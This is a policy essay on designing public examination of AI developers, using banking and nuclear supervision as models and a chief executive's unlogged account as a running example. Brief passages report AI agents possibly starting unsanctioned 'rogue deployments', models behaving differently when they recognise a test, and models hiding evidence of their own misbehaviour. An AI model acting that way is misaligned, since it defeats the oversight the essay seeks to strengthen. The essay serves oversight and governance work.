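An account that can use the models but never appears in the logs is either idle or exempt from logging, and the examiner can tell which from the settings history. The register lists who approved the exemption, why, and, if the company keeps it properly, when it ends. The examiner can then ask why the company didn't keep logging this account and have an outside lawyer review the logs, which would have kept the talks secret without leaving a gap in the logs.

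| What happened | Would an audit of the paid products find it? | Would an examination of the whole company find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The account exists | Probably not | Yes, from the full list of accounts |
| Its use leaves no logs | No | Yes, by comparing that list with the logs |
| The chief executive approved this | Only if the products share the register | Yes, if someone recorded it |
| What the user did with the model | No | No, apart from traces in other systems |
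| A spoken order to use a colleague's account instead | No | Only if an employee reports it |

If the exception lasted three weeks, the examiner can prove little more than a three-week gap. Both reviews would probably also miss a chief executive who made no exception and instead asked a trusted engineer, in person, to do the work from an ordinary account. The logs would be complete and list the work under the engineer's name, though an examiner who read them might wonder about the requests.

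### Setting the scope

Bank examiners can choose what to look at because the law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. An AI supervisor would need a law of similar breadth. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If a law covered only models, a company could object that its register of exceptions doesn't belong to any model, but a law about developers would cover the register because it is plainly a company record.

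Reviewing a whole company is feasible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR judged that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The review depended on the companies' goodwill, though, and any of them could have withdrawn midway without the public learning of it.

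Auditors who rely on a company's goodwill also have to bargain over scope. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, says in a statement quoted by thezvi that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. An examiner with legal powers could request these without negotiating.

This power should transfer more easily than most, but an examiner can't ask for a system the company has never mentioned. Bank examiners know roughly what a bank contains because they have examined thousands. An AI supervisor would start without that experience, so the law should make each developer keep an inventory of the models it is training or using internally, the systems that hold them and the accounts with privileged access. A senior officer would sign the inventory, and if they knowingly left out the exempt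 account, they would be making a false statement to a public authority, which should be easier to prove than unlogged misuse of a model.

### Unannounced access when there is little to see

An unannounced visit would reveal less at an AI developer's office than at a nuclear site, where an inspector can find a fire door wedged open. AI development leaves few physical traces, and an engineer can restore a logging setting in seconds from almost anywhere.

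Surprise is still useful if it applies to the records. If the examiner gives a week's notice before reviewing privileged accounts, somebody can end the chief executive's exception the day before, and the current settings will look fine. If the examiner can read the settings at any time, the company can't time its changes to the review. A developer would also need an equivalent of the nuclear rule that stops staff from announcing an inspector's arrival. Employees who help with an examiner's query, or notice one, should not be allowed to warn the managers whose accounts it concerns.

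The voluntary schemes may make it harder for evaluators to surprise a company. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include having the companies' employees observe embedded teams to prevent leaks of trade secrets. Those employees could also tell managers which records interested the evaluators. A company could address the legitimate worry about leaks by recording what examiners copy and keeping that record from the executives under review.

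A surprise visit would be more useful at a data centre. Examiners could compare the machines there with the developer's inventory and might find a cluster the developer had left out. Because developers rent much of their computing power, the law would also have to cover data centre owners, as the Bank Service Company Act covers banks' suppliers.

### Interviews the company does not arrange

The engineer who turned off the logging is the best witness to the exception, and perhaps the only person besides the account's user who would know if the stated reason was false. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that a company's employees "help you find your blind spots." An inspector at a nuclear plant can often check a worker's story by looking at the pump, but an AI examiner has fewer things to look at and so depends more on what people say.

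An examiner would have trouble reaching that engineer under the AI companies' present terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. CNBC reported that Balesni also says his former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is in a dispute with his former employer, but employees can be too afraid to speak even if their fear is exaggerated.

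A supervisor would need the right to choose whom it interviews and to see them without a manager or company lawyer present. Confidentiality agreements should not apply to these conversations, and employees should have the same protection from punishment as nuclear workers. It would also help if the law obliged people to answer, because that would give an engineer an excuse for sharing information that would look disloyal if volunteered.

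Those protections work less well in small groups. If only three people knew about the exception, the chief executive could guess who talked. The supervisor could make guessing harder by interviewing every administrator of the research systems once a year, so that being interviewed wouldn't identify anyone as the source. Each administrator would get the same questions, including whether anyone senior has asked them to bypass a control. Some employees will still lie or keep quiet, particularly if they own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

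### Logs and exceptions that the leaders control

A dishonest bank has trouble falsifying all of its records because other companies hold matching ones. If it invents a payment, the bank that supposedly received the money has no record of it. Nuclear inspectors can compare a logbook with the equipment. But when an employee queries an internal AI model, there may be no record outside the company, and its leaders can order staff to change the records inside. This is probably the most serious difference between AI developers and the older industries.

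Even an honest company may hand over incomplete records. Reuters reported that the outside researchers reviewing the Hugging Face break-in received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Nothing in that account shows that OpenAI hid anything. But a reviewer who depends on a company to select the records may not notice such gaps.

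Direct read access would let a supervisor see records that the developer had not selected. It looks technically feasible, since ITPro reports that OpenAI says it gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, as one way to give auditors secure access to non-public information. A supervisor could read the usage logs on the developer's premises and would seldom need to take a copy. That matters because, as Wills warns, access to a company's secrets could make the supervisor a target for hackers.

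Read access is no help if the logs are false or missing, so a developer would also have to change how it keeps them:

- No single person, including the chief executive, could alter or delete a log.
- Turning off logging for any account would require approval from someone who does not report to the chief executive.
- The system would notify the supervisor automatically whenever someone turned logging off.
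- The company would keep the logs, the settings history and the register of exceptions for several years.

In the example, the supervisor would have learned of the exemption the day it began, before the gap grew to three weeks. An executive could still conspire with the people who run the logging system, but would have to involve more of them. For large jobs, the supervisor could also ask the cloud provider how much computing the developer used. The provider's bill would show that a job had run, but not why.

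Nobody can read all of these logs, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in found. It makes sense for an examiner to start with a register of exceptions, which lists the cases in which someone had the authority to avoid a rule. The register is far shorter, perhaps a few hundred entries a year at a large company. The examiner would then read the full logs only where an exception looked odd or an employee had raised a concern.

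Messages are another useful record. Financial firms generally have to keep business messages on channels that supervisors can later read, and an AI law could require the same of developers. Executives can avoid leaving a record by talking in person, as bankers sometimes do, but an engineer who receives an improper order may well ask for it in writing.

### Tests without an agreed measure of safety

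The NRC can grade a finding by how much it adds to the yearly chance of damage to a reactor core, but no comparable number exists for an AI model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less accurate as the systems grow more complex. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint work that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

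There is no agreed measure of a model's risk, so a supervisor that rated each model from green to red would give a false impression of precision. The lack of a measure is also an argument for supervision, since a legislature can't write a sensible numerical limit into law without one, while an examiner can weigh several kinds of evidence. METR did this in its risk report when it asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause a particular kind of harm, and explained its answers. But a company can dispute such a judgement more easily than a measurement, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the examiner was too strict or too lenient.

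Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. Tests of those controls also have clearer pass marks than tests of the model. An examiner could arrange for a harmless test account to drop out of the usage logs and count the days until the company's monitoring detected the gap. The examiner could also send an administrator a written request, apparently from a senior executive, to exempt an account without the usual approvals. The administrator would pass by refusing the request and reporting it.

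This adapts the force-on-force exercise to an office, and it needs the same protection from the people it tests. An independent director would have to know in advance, so that nobody mistook the exercise for a real attack, but the chief executive would not. The authority should also write the scenario, as the NRC did until 2026. OpenAI and METR have run a voluntary exercise to stress-test OpenAI's monitors. A broader one was awaiting agreement on its scope in November, according to the OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes.

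A good result would show that staff follow the procedure when they receive a strange written request. It would be much weaker evidence of whether the same administrator would refuse the real chief executive asking in person with a plausible reason.

Some questions do require tests of the model, such as whether it would hide evidence of its own misbehaviour. Mother Jones reports that, for those questions, METR wants access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same question. That is a lot to ask, because a company's training methods may be its most valuable secret, and the exempt account doesn't require such access. A law could give examiners routine access to records of who used a model, but require a written justification before they look at how the company trains one. The standard for that justification should not be too high,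 because Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about loss of control.

### Findings that last longer than the model

A national bank has 30 days to answer a finding with a plan, which is longer than almost any AI test takes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave no outside evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access before it released GPT-5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists two weeks for METR's work on a coding model in November 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The groups were testing different things, so this doesn't prove that the time is shrinking.

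A finding about one version of a model could be obsolete before the developer fixed the problem, so the supervisor should direct its findings at the developer's controls, which change more slowly. For example, a finding that one person can authorize the company to stop logging a privileged account would apply equally to the next model. An examiner could track it until it was resolved, much as the OCC does, but would have to set shorter deadlines. A developer can turn logging back on within a day, and should have to suspend the account until it does. Changing who may approve exceptions might take a month.

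The law should also avoid the financial test in the new rule for bank examiners, because an unlogged account might never cost an AI developer any money. A better test would be whether a weakness lets someone use a dangerous model, or copy its weights, without leaving a reliable record.

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners found problems and then took too long to press for corrections. An AI developer could go through several models during the same delay, so the consequences of a missed deadline should be settled in advance, as in the NRC's Action Matrix. For example, if the company had not closed the logging gap within a week, the supervisor could order it to stop using the affected model internally until it did. METR designed its review of the four developers to be repeated and tentatively planned another for late 2026, but a voluntary reviewer can only ask whether the companies have fixed the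 problems it found last time.

### Going round the chief executive to the board

When a senior executive has approved an exception, an AI supervisor could report it to the board, as bank examiners do. Sending the finding about the exempt account to the chief executive who approved it would be pointless. The supervisor could instead tell a named independent director within a day or two of finding such an exception, and the law could exclude the executive from the board's discussion.

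The board can also find out things that the examiner can't. In the example, the stated reason for the exception was secret takeover talks. Directors would normally know about any serious talks, so if none of them has heard of any, the exception looks much worse. The examiner learns this without searching any logs.

This route works only if directors can act against the chief executive. Bank directors have a strong reason to, since a supervisor can remove or fine them if they ignore their duties. AI developers' boards vary in their power over the chief executive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can replace its directors. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but they took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

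A statute could require a committee of directors whom the chief executive can't dismiss, with its own lawyers and budget. That would help at a company with dispersed shareholders. Where one person controls the votes, no committee is likely to be fully independent, so the supervisor would need the power to act if the board did nothing by a fixed date. The supervisor could then order the company to end the exception, or bar the executive from approving others.

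### What the public could read

Bank supervisors keep examinations secret mainly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank, a risk AI developers don't face because they have no depositors. But AI developers do have trade secrets, and a report on an unrepaired weakness could help a thief. The NRC is a closer precedent because it publishes safety findings and withholds security details. In the example, the supervisor could report publicly that one privileged account operated without logs for three weeks, that a senior executive approved this, and that the company could not establish what the account's user had done. None of that would help a hacker, particularly if the supervisor waited until the company had closed the gap.

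Evaluators who depend on an invitation find it harder to be so blunt. METR let the four developers redact non-public information from its risk report, and mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. METR and Redwood also told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report. They stand by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure. An examiner with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

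The evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is a feature of the voluntary schemes worth copying into law. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such "meta-transparency" rights in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Bank examiners publish nothing similar about individual banks. A supervisor's report on an AI developer should state which records were missing and which people the supervisor could not interview. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention the chief executive's account, a reader may assume that someone checked it.

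A supervisor could also compare companies, as bank examiners do privately in their horizontal reviews. METR tried not to invite such comparisons. A public authority could publish how many logging exceptions each developer had granted in a year, how long they lasted and how many the chief executive had approved personally. The numbers would need careful definitions, or companies would rename their exceptions to keep them out of the count. But a company whose chief executive had approved forty exceptions would be under pressure to explain why if its rivals' chief executives had approved two.

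## Should a public body examine AI developers itself or inspect their auditors?

A law could give an examiner's powers to civil servants, to private auditors or to some mixture of the two. There are three main designs:

- direct examination: public employees inspect the developer, as bank examiners inspect banks
- inspected auditors: the developer hires a private auditor, and a public body inspects the auditor's work, as the PCAOB does
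- appointed auditors: a public authority picks a private auditor, tells it what to examine and receives its report

The chief executive's account without logs is a useful test of all three.

### The account without logs under each design

In a direct examination, the public body sets the scope, and its own staff need the expertise to carry it out. The developer's chief executive has no say in who the examiners are, but can still give orders orally, keep an exception out of the register, or complain to the examiners' superiors.

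If the examiners miss the account and someone is harmed, the victims probably can't recover money from the government. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the largest shareholder of a failed savings institution sought $100 million for negligent supervision. The Supreme Court ruled against him because federal law protects regulators' policy judgements from such suits, even in day-to-day supervision. Examiners can therefore write blunt findings without fearing a lawsuit, but they also face one less penalty for carelessness.

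If a public body inspects the auditors, the law can define the scope of an audit, but the auditor interprets it and the developer picks the auditor. The audit firm has most of the expertise. A chief executive can look for the firm least likely to ask about exceptions, argue over the audit's scope, and hint that next year's contract is in doubt. The public inspectors arrive later and, like the PCAOB's, see only what is in the auditor's file, so they would not notice that the exempt account was missing from it.

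Audit firms can also be sued, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this will make them timid. An AI developer has far more capital than an auditor and might sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, so auditors might refuse to work on the riskiest systems. The proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", which legally protects auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. If the protection is too broad, neither the developer nor the auditor will answer for a harm that the audit should have caught.

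The small number of developers makes auditors' independence harder to protect. In other fields, a client counts as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited five AI developers for equal fees and did no other work would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

A public body that appoints the auditor takes that choice away from the developer, as the Gujarat trial and the Italian draw took it away from those being audited. British financial regulators have a similar power under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lets them require a report on a firm by a "skilled person", often from an accounting or law firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover and either approves the firm's choice of reviewer or appoints one itself. The firm pays in both cases.

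What a report says can depend on who instructs the reviewer. In 2014, PwC's consulting arm paid $25 million after New York's Department of Financial Services found that it had softened a report to regulators at the request of its client, a Japanese bank. An authority that hires the reviewer itself can insist on seeing drafts before the company does.

Auditors appointed by the authority want repeat business from it, so they have a reason to be thorough. But a chief executive can still offer them consulting work later, and still controls the records they see. The authority must also know enough to write good instructions. If it asks only for a review of commercial products, the auditor will miss the exempt account for the same reason that a SOC 2 auditor would. The contract or the law would also have to say who is liable for mistakes. If the developer can sue the auditor, a chief executive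 can use that threat to soften a finding.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor must accept without checking. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does | What could stay hidden | Estimated cost |
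|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system through an API and reads selected documents | Anything the company conceals on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, reads decision records and interviews staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
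| AAL-3, high | Several years | Can examine any system or decision and reviews safety exceptions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Uses several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be those that had produced a system no more than three months behind the best within the past year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research lasts about as long as an AAL-2 audit, but the published terms don't include the decision records or the range of interviews that AAL-2 calls for.

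An AAL-1 auditor would probably never see the exempt account. An AAL-2 auditor might find it if the sample included the research systems. An AAL-3 auditor reviews safety exceptions as the company grants them, so they should find the account almost immediately. AAL-3 as a whole is not feasible yet, partly because it depends on reliable records of everything a company uses its computing power for. But reviewing a register of exceptions needs no new technology, so a legislature could require that review now.

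Brundage and colleagues warn that audits have "a weak track record at detecting deliberate fraud". They conclude that an audit regime should either state which kinds of deception it does not cover or include unusually deep access, intensive tests and strong penalties for lying. One of their examples is Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there. Germany's public financial regulator missed the fraud too, so replacing private auditors with public employees would not by itself solve the problem.

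Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to keep auditors honest. It would accredit audit firms and set standards that take effect only with government approval. It could fine firms or withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second auditor repeat the first one's work with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Its board would need many members from outside both the AI industry and the audit profession, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

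They are less sure who should pay the auditors. They think developers' payments create a serious risk of rubber-stamping, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The options include levies on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Insurers have good reason to want accurate information about a faulty product, but less reason to care about a chief executive who uses a model to spy on opponents, because they are unlikely to cover deliberate wrongdoing by the company's own head.

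### Which checks should the state run itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the state a larger role. It compares who does the auditing in nine industry regimes, most of them American. In aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies do much of the work themselves. For radio devices and company accounts, private firms do most of it. The paper explains the pattern mainly by how dangerous and poorly understood the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Higher levels of each favour public auditing. A large number of audits favours private firms, because a public body cannot carry them all out.

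For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Experts appointed by the public body could do some of these tests. Private auditors under public oversight would handle most governance and security audits, as well as the simpler tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

Stein and colleagues' comparison shows which arrangements governments have chosen, but they say they did not measure how well those arrangements work. They assume that an auditing regime works well if it suits the conditions of its industry. Some of their measures are also rough. For example, they estimate public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results.

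Brundage and colleagues think governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They also prefer to spread oversight among several institutions so that none holds too much power. Yet they acknowledge that government testers have found problems that developers then fixed, and they expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement. The main disagreement is therefore about who should test the models.

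Both papers leave most governance and security audits to private firms, although these are the audits most likely to uncover misconduct by a company's leaders. Stein and colleagues reason that such audits are well established in other industries and seldom expose information that could harm the public. That reasoning suits routine checks, such as whether a company has a password policy, but established security audits are weakest at dealing with management override, in which executives bypass the company's own controls.

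By their own criteria, however, a public examiner, or an auditor appointed by the authority, would be a better choice for reviewing senior executives' exceptions and interviewing the staff who carried them out. Under those criteria, auditors chosen by the company are suitable only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, and there is no standard test for a chief executive who evades the company's controls.

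A public body could also staff an examination of a company's controls more easily than tests of its models. Comparing two lists of accounts and questioning administrators are ordinary tasks for a bank IT examiner, while testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires much rarer skills. The authority could examine the controls itself and appoint outside specialists for the model tests it cannot staff, though tests involving classified information would have to stay with people with security clearances.

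A public body needs technical staff even if it only inspects private auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management. A regulator that does not understand the technology may end up approving whatever the people it relies on decide.

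### How many examiners would five developers need?

Estimates based on banks and nuclear plants differ widely. The table multiplies three figures by five: the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, the number of resident inspectors the NRC has at each plant, and King's inspection hours for a typical two-reactor site. In the table, 2,000 hours counts as one person's working year.

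| Yardstick | For one bank or plant | For five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Federal Reserve team, 2014 | 15 to 20 people | 75 to 100 people |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | 2 people | 10 people |
| Nuclear inspection before the 2026 cuts | 2,018 hours a year | 10,090 hours, or about 5 people |
| Nuclear inspection as proposed in 2026 | 1,245 hours a year | 6,225 hours, or about 3 people |

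The nuclear hours understate the staff needed. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) describes them as time spent on direct inspection, which would normally exclude preparing for visits and writing reports. Two resident inspectors together work about 4,000 hours a year, twice King's old total. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* gives a higher figure, "thousands of inspection hours for each reactor", which may include preparation and reporting.

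Nuclear inspectors also benefit from familiarity with what they inspect. Of the 95 reactors under the NRC's oversight process, 90 were in the best performance category for 2025. An AI supervisor would examine companies whose systems change every few months, and it would have no settled list of things to check. The bank figure is therefore the better starting point for examining a developer's controls.

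Model tests would require more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that some model or security audits could take up to a dozen auditors for one threat. An authority that tested for three threats, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, would therefore need up to 36 testers. One group of that size could test all five developers' models in turn. If all five released models at about the same time, the authority might need five groups, or up to 180 testers.

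The total is then about 110 to 280 people, before adding lawyers and managers:

- low estimate: 75 examiners + 36 testers = 111
- high estimate: 100 examiners + 180 testers = 280

Stein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They scaled the staff of other US regulators to the size of the AI industry and estimated that a public body heavily involved in audits would need hundreds of employees. They call their figures rough, and the industry size they used, $25 billion in 2024, is now out of date. But more revenue does not necessarily mean more audits, because a few large companies still earn most of it.

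The existing public bodies are near the bottom of this range at best. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while CAISI, its American counterpart, has substantially less. AISI could probably supply the 36 testers, but only by taking them off research and other work. It also has no legal power to examine a developer's accounts or exceptions. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but those staff also support research, promote the use of AI and coordinate policy. An office of that size can investigate a few serious cases, but it could not give each of five developers a permanent team of 15 to 20.

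Hiring private auditors would not avoid the shortage of specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 employees, Apollo Research has 15 to 20, and the whole field of frontier AI safety evaluation has perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists. A public authority and the new audit firms would compete for the same people. The shortage is less severe for examining controls, since banks, accounting firms and security companies already employ many people who could learn to do it.

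### Fees and the pay gap

Regulated companies usually pay for their own supervision, but they cannot refuse to pay an examiner they dislike. National banks pay the OCC twice a year, based mainly on their assets, and those in poor condition pay a surcharge. Nuclear licensees pay an annual fee and an hourly rate for inspections, because Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry. Listed companies contribute to the PCAOB based largely on their market value.

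An AI authority could use a similar formula. At an assumed annual cost of $300,000 per employee, including offices and equipment, a staff of 111 to 280 would cost about $33 million to $84 million. If five developers split this equally, each would pay roughly $7 million to $17 million a year, or less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Even the higher total is less than a quarter of the PCAOB's 2026 budget.

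Compulsory fees do not guarantee independence if a company can choose its regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. That agency depended on fees from the institutions it oversaw, so it had an interest in attracting and keeping large ones. An AI authority would need to be the only regulator available to developers. If a developer left, the law should make the remaining ones cover the shortfall, because a single departure could otherwise cut the authority's income by a fifth.

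A public body may find it harder to offer salaries that attract specialists than to raise the money. Most US federal employees on the general pay scale earn less than $200,000, while AI developers advertise many research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. It has still hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so pay is not decisive for everyone.

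A legislature could exempt an AI authority from the ordinary pay scale, as Congress has done for bank regulators. Brundage and colleagues see higher pay as one advantage of a body like the PCAOB, which is legally a private non-profit. Doubling the assumed cost to $600,000 per employee would raise the annual total to between $67 million and $168 million, still less than half of the PCAOB's budget. The authority could also keep a list of accredited academics and other specialists to call on when several developers release models at once, as Stein and colleagues suggest.

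Many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would examine, and shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a developer from leading its audit, but would let them help with narrow technical tasks if they disclosed the stake. A public authority could adopt the same rule and let a former employee who holds shares help test a model, but not review the chief executive's exceptions.

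## What if the authority that sets the scope is weak, captured or abusive?

If an authority hires examiners from AI developers, some will later leave to work for AI developers. An examiner who hopes for such a job has a reason not to press the chief executive about an account without logs. This is one cause of regulatory capture, which GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) defines as a regulator acting for private interests, such as those of the industry it regulates, in ways that harm the public. Capture can also happen without any prospect of a job, because examiners who spend years among clever, confident people at one company may come to see its problems the way its managers do.

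### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision. In his confidential 2009 report, Beim wrote that staff widely believed supervisors had deferred too much to banks and so had been less forceful in finding and following up problems. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprinted investigation, one supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark. He says they were embarrassed and gave no argument, and he left it in.

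Three weeks is rather soon for a job offer to be the explanation, so the remark suggests a shared outlook. But it is one person's impression, and Beim was collecting opinions without measuring leniency.

The New York Fed later hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded meetings with colleagues. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that her findings were the reason. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, so no court decided who was right.

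### What the evidence says about jobs

Federal law bars certain senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. For most agencies, the bar depends on salary, and in 2021 it began at $172,400. An official who wants to be useful to a future employer therefore has a reason to earn slightly less than the threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, studied the pay records of 22 million federal employees and found that staff at 33 agencies, including the FDIC and the SEC, clustered just below it. They estimate that about half the staff at these agencies accept $6,400 less in pay to avoid the bar.

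When the rule was extended to the SEC in 2014, the job prospects of SEC lawyers above the threshold became worse outside the agency, and those lawyers increased their enforcement work. This suggests that the hope of a private job had been making them more lenient.

Other research is more reassuring. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) traced the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. In a later summary, *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), they report that the pattern of moves does not fit a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. They suggest "regulatory schooling" instead, in which examiners who enforce complicated rules learn skills that banks will pay for. Both accounts may be true, since a bank can value a strict examiner's knowledge while some examiners are still lenient to avoid offending a possible employer.

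A longer cooling-off period seems to do little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the one-year bar to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent, because staff can keep their salaries below the threshold that triggers the bar. Doubling the chance that the agency catches and reprimands a lenient official would reduce leniency by 50 percent, though it would also shrink the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent. These figures come from a model, not a trial of either policy. They are still a reason for an AI authority to tie its restrictions to a person's duties instead of their pay, and to put more effort into checking examiners' work.

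People have long worried that restricting examiners' moves to industry would deter recruits. In 1934 a senator proposed barring federal examiners from joining banks for two years, but dropped the idea after one examiner testified that the job otherwise offered nothing to look forward to. Recruitment would be a serious worry for an AI authority too, since there are few specialists to hire and developers pay so much more.

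The OCC already has a restriction based on duties, which bars a senior examiner of a large bank from taking pay from that bank for a year after leaving the agency. The OCC is also supposed to review an examiner's recent work if the examiner is about to join a bank they examined. GAO reported in 2019 that 86 OCC employees had left for banks or their parent companies in three years, and that 59 of them had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials. One of these employees' exit questionnaires and one of the 16 reviews the OCC carried out pointed to possible ethics violations, and the OCC referred those employees to the Treasury's inspector general. It did no review in three other cases, although the employee had recently worked on matters involving the new employer, and its written procedures dated from 1999.

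GAO also found that bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and called OCC executives, who did not have to record the conversation. The OCC replied that talking to banks is essential to understanding them. That is true, but the chief executive of an AI developer could make a similar call about the exempt account, and the examiners might never learn why their finding was dropped. A law could require senior officials to record every such contact in a file that the examiners can read.

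Rotation is the usual remedy when examiners come to share the outlook of the company they examine. The Federal Reserve and the OCC move the people who lead large-bank supervision to another bank after a few years. The FDIC rotates its examiners in charge but not the case managers who oversee large banks, and it rejected GAO's advice to rotate them too. GAO has since repeated the advice, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO based its advice on general standards of independence and did not measure whether rotated staff are stricter. Rotation also loses knowledge, which is a bigger problem at an AI developer whose systems take a year to learn. But with only five developers to examine, an examiner who moves brings useful knowledge of how another company handles its exceptions.

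Commissioned audits are also vulnerable to capture. An examiner might later get a job at the company, but the company already pays a commissioned auditor's fee. The auditor's staff can also leave to work for the client, and people often move between audit firms and the companies they audit.

An industry body would bring the companies closer still. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes one modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. It could pay market wages and borrow technical staff from the developers. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The paper argues that every scheme risks capture, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. That is a fair point, and such a body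 might write good technical standards, but it would be a poor choice for investigating a chief executive whose company has a seat on its board.

### When a government narrows the inspections

Officials can weaken an authority even if they accept nothing from the companies it oversees. In 2025 and 2026, they raised the threshold for bank examiners' findings, cut nuclear inspection hours and replaced almost all of the PCAOB's board. Tarullo also cites reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30 percent. Anyone who wants a public authority to examine an AI developer has to expect that a later government may weaken that authority too.

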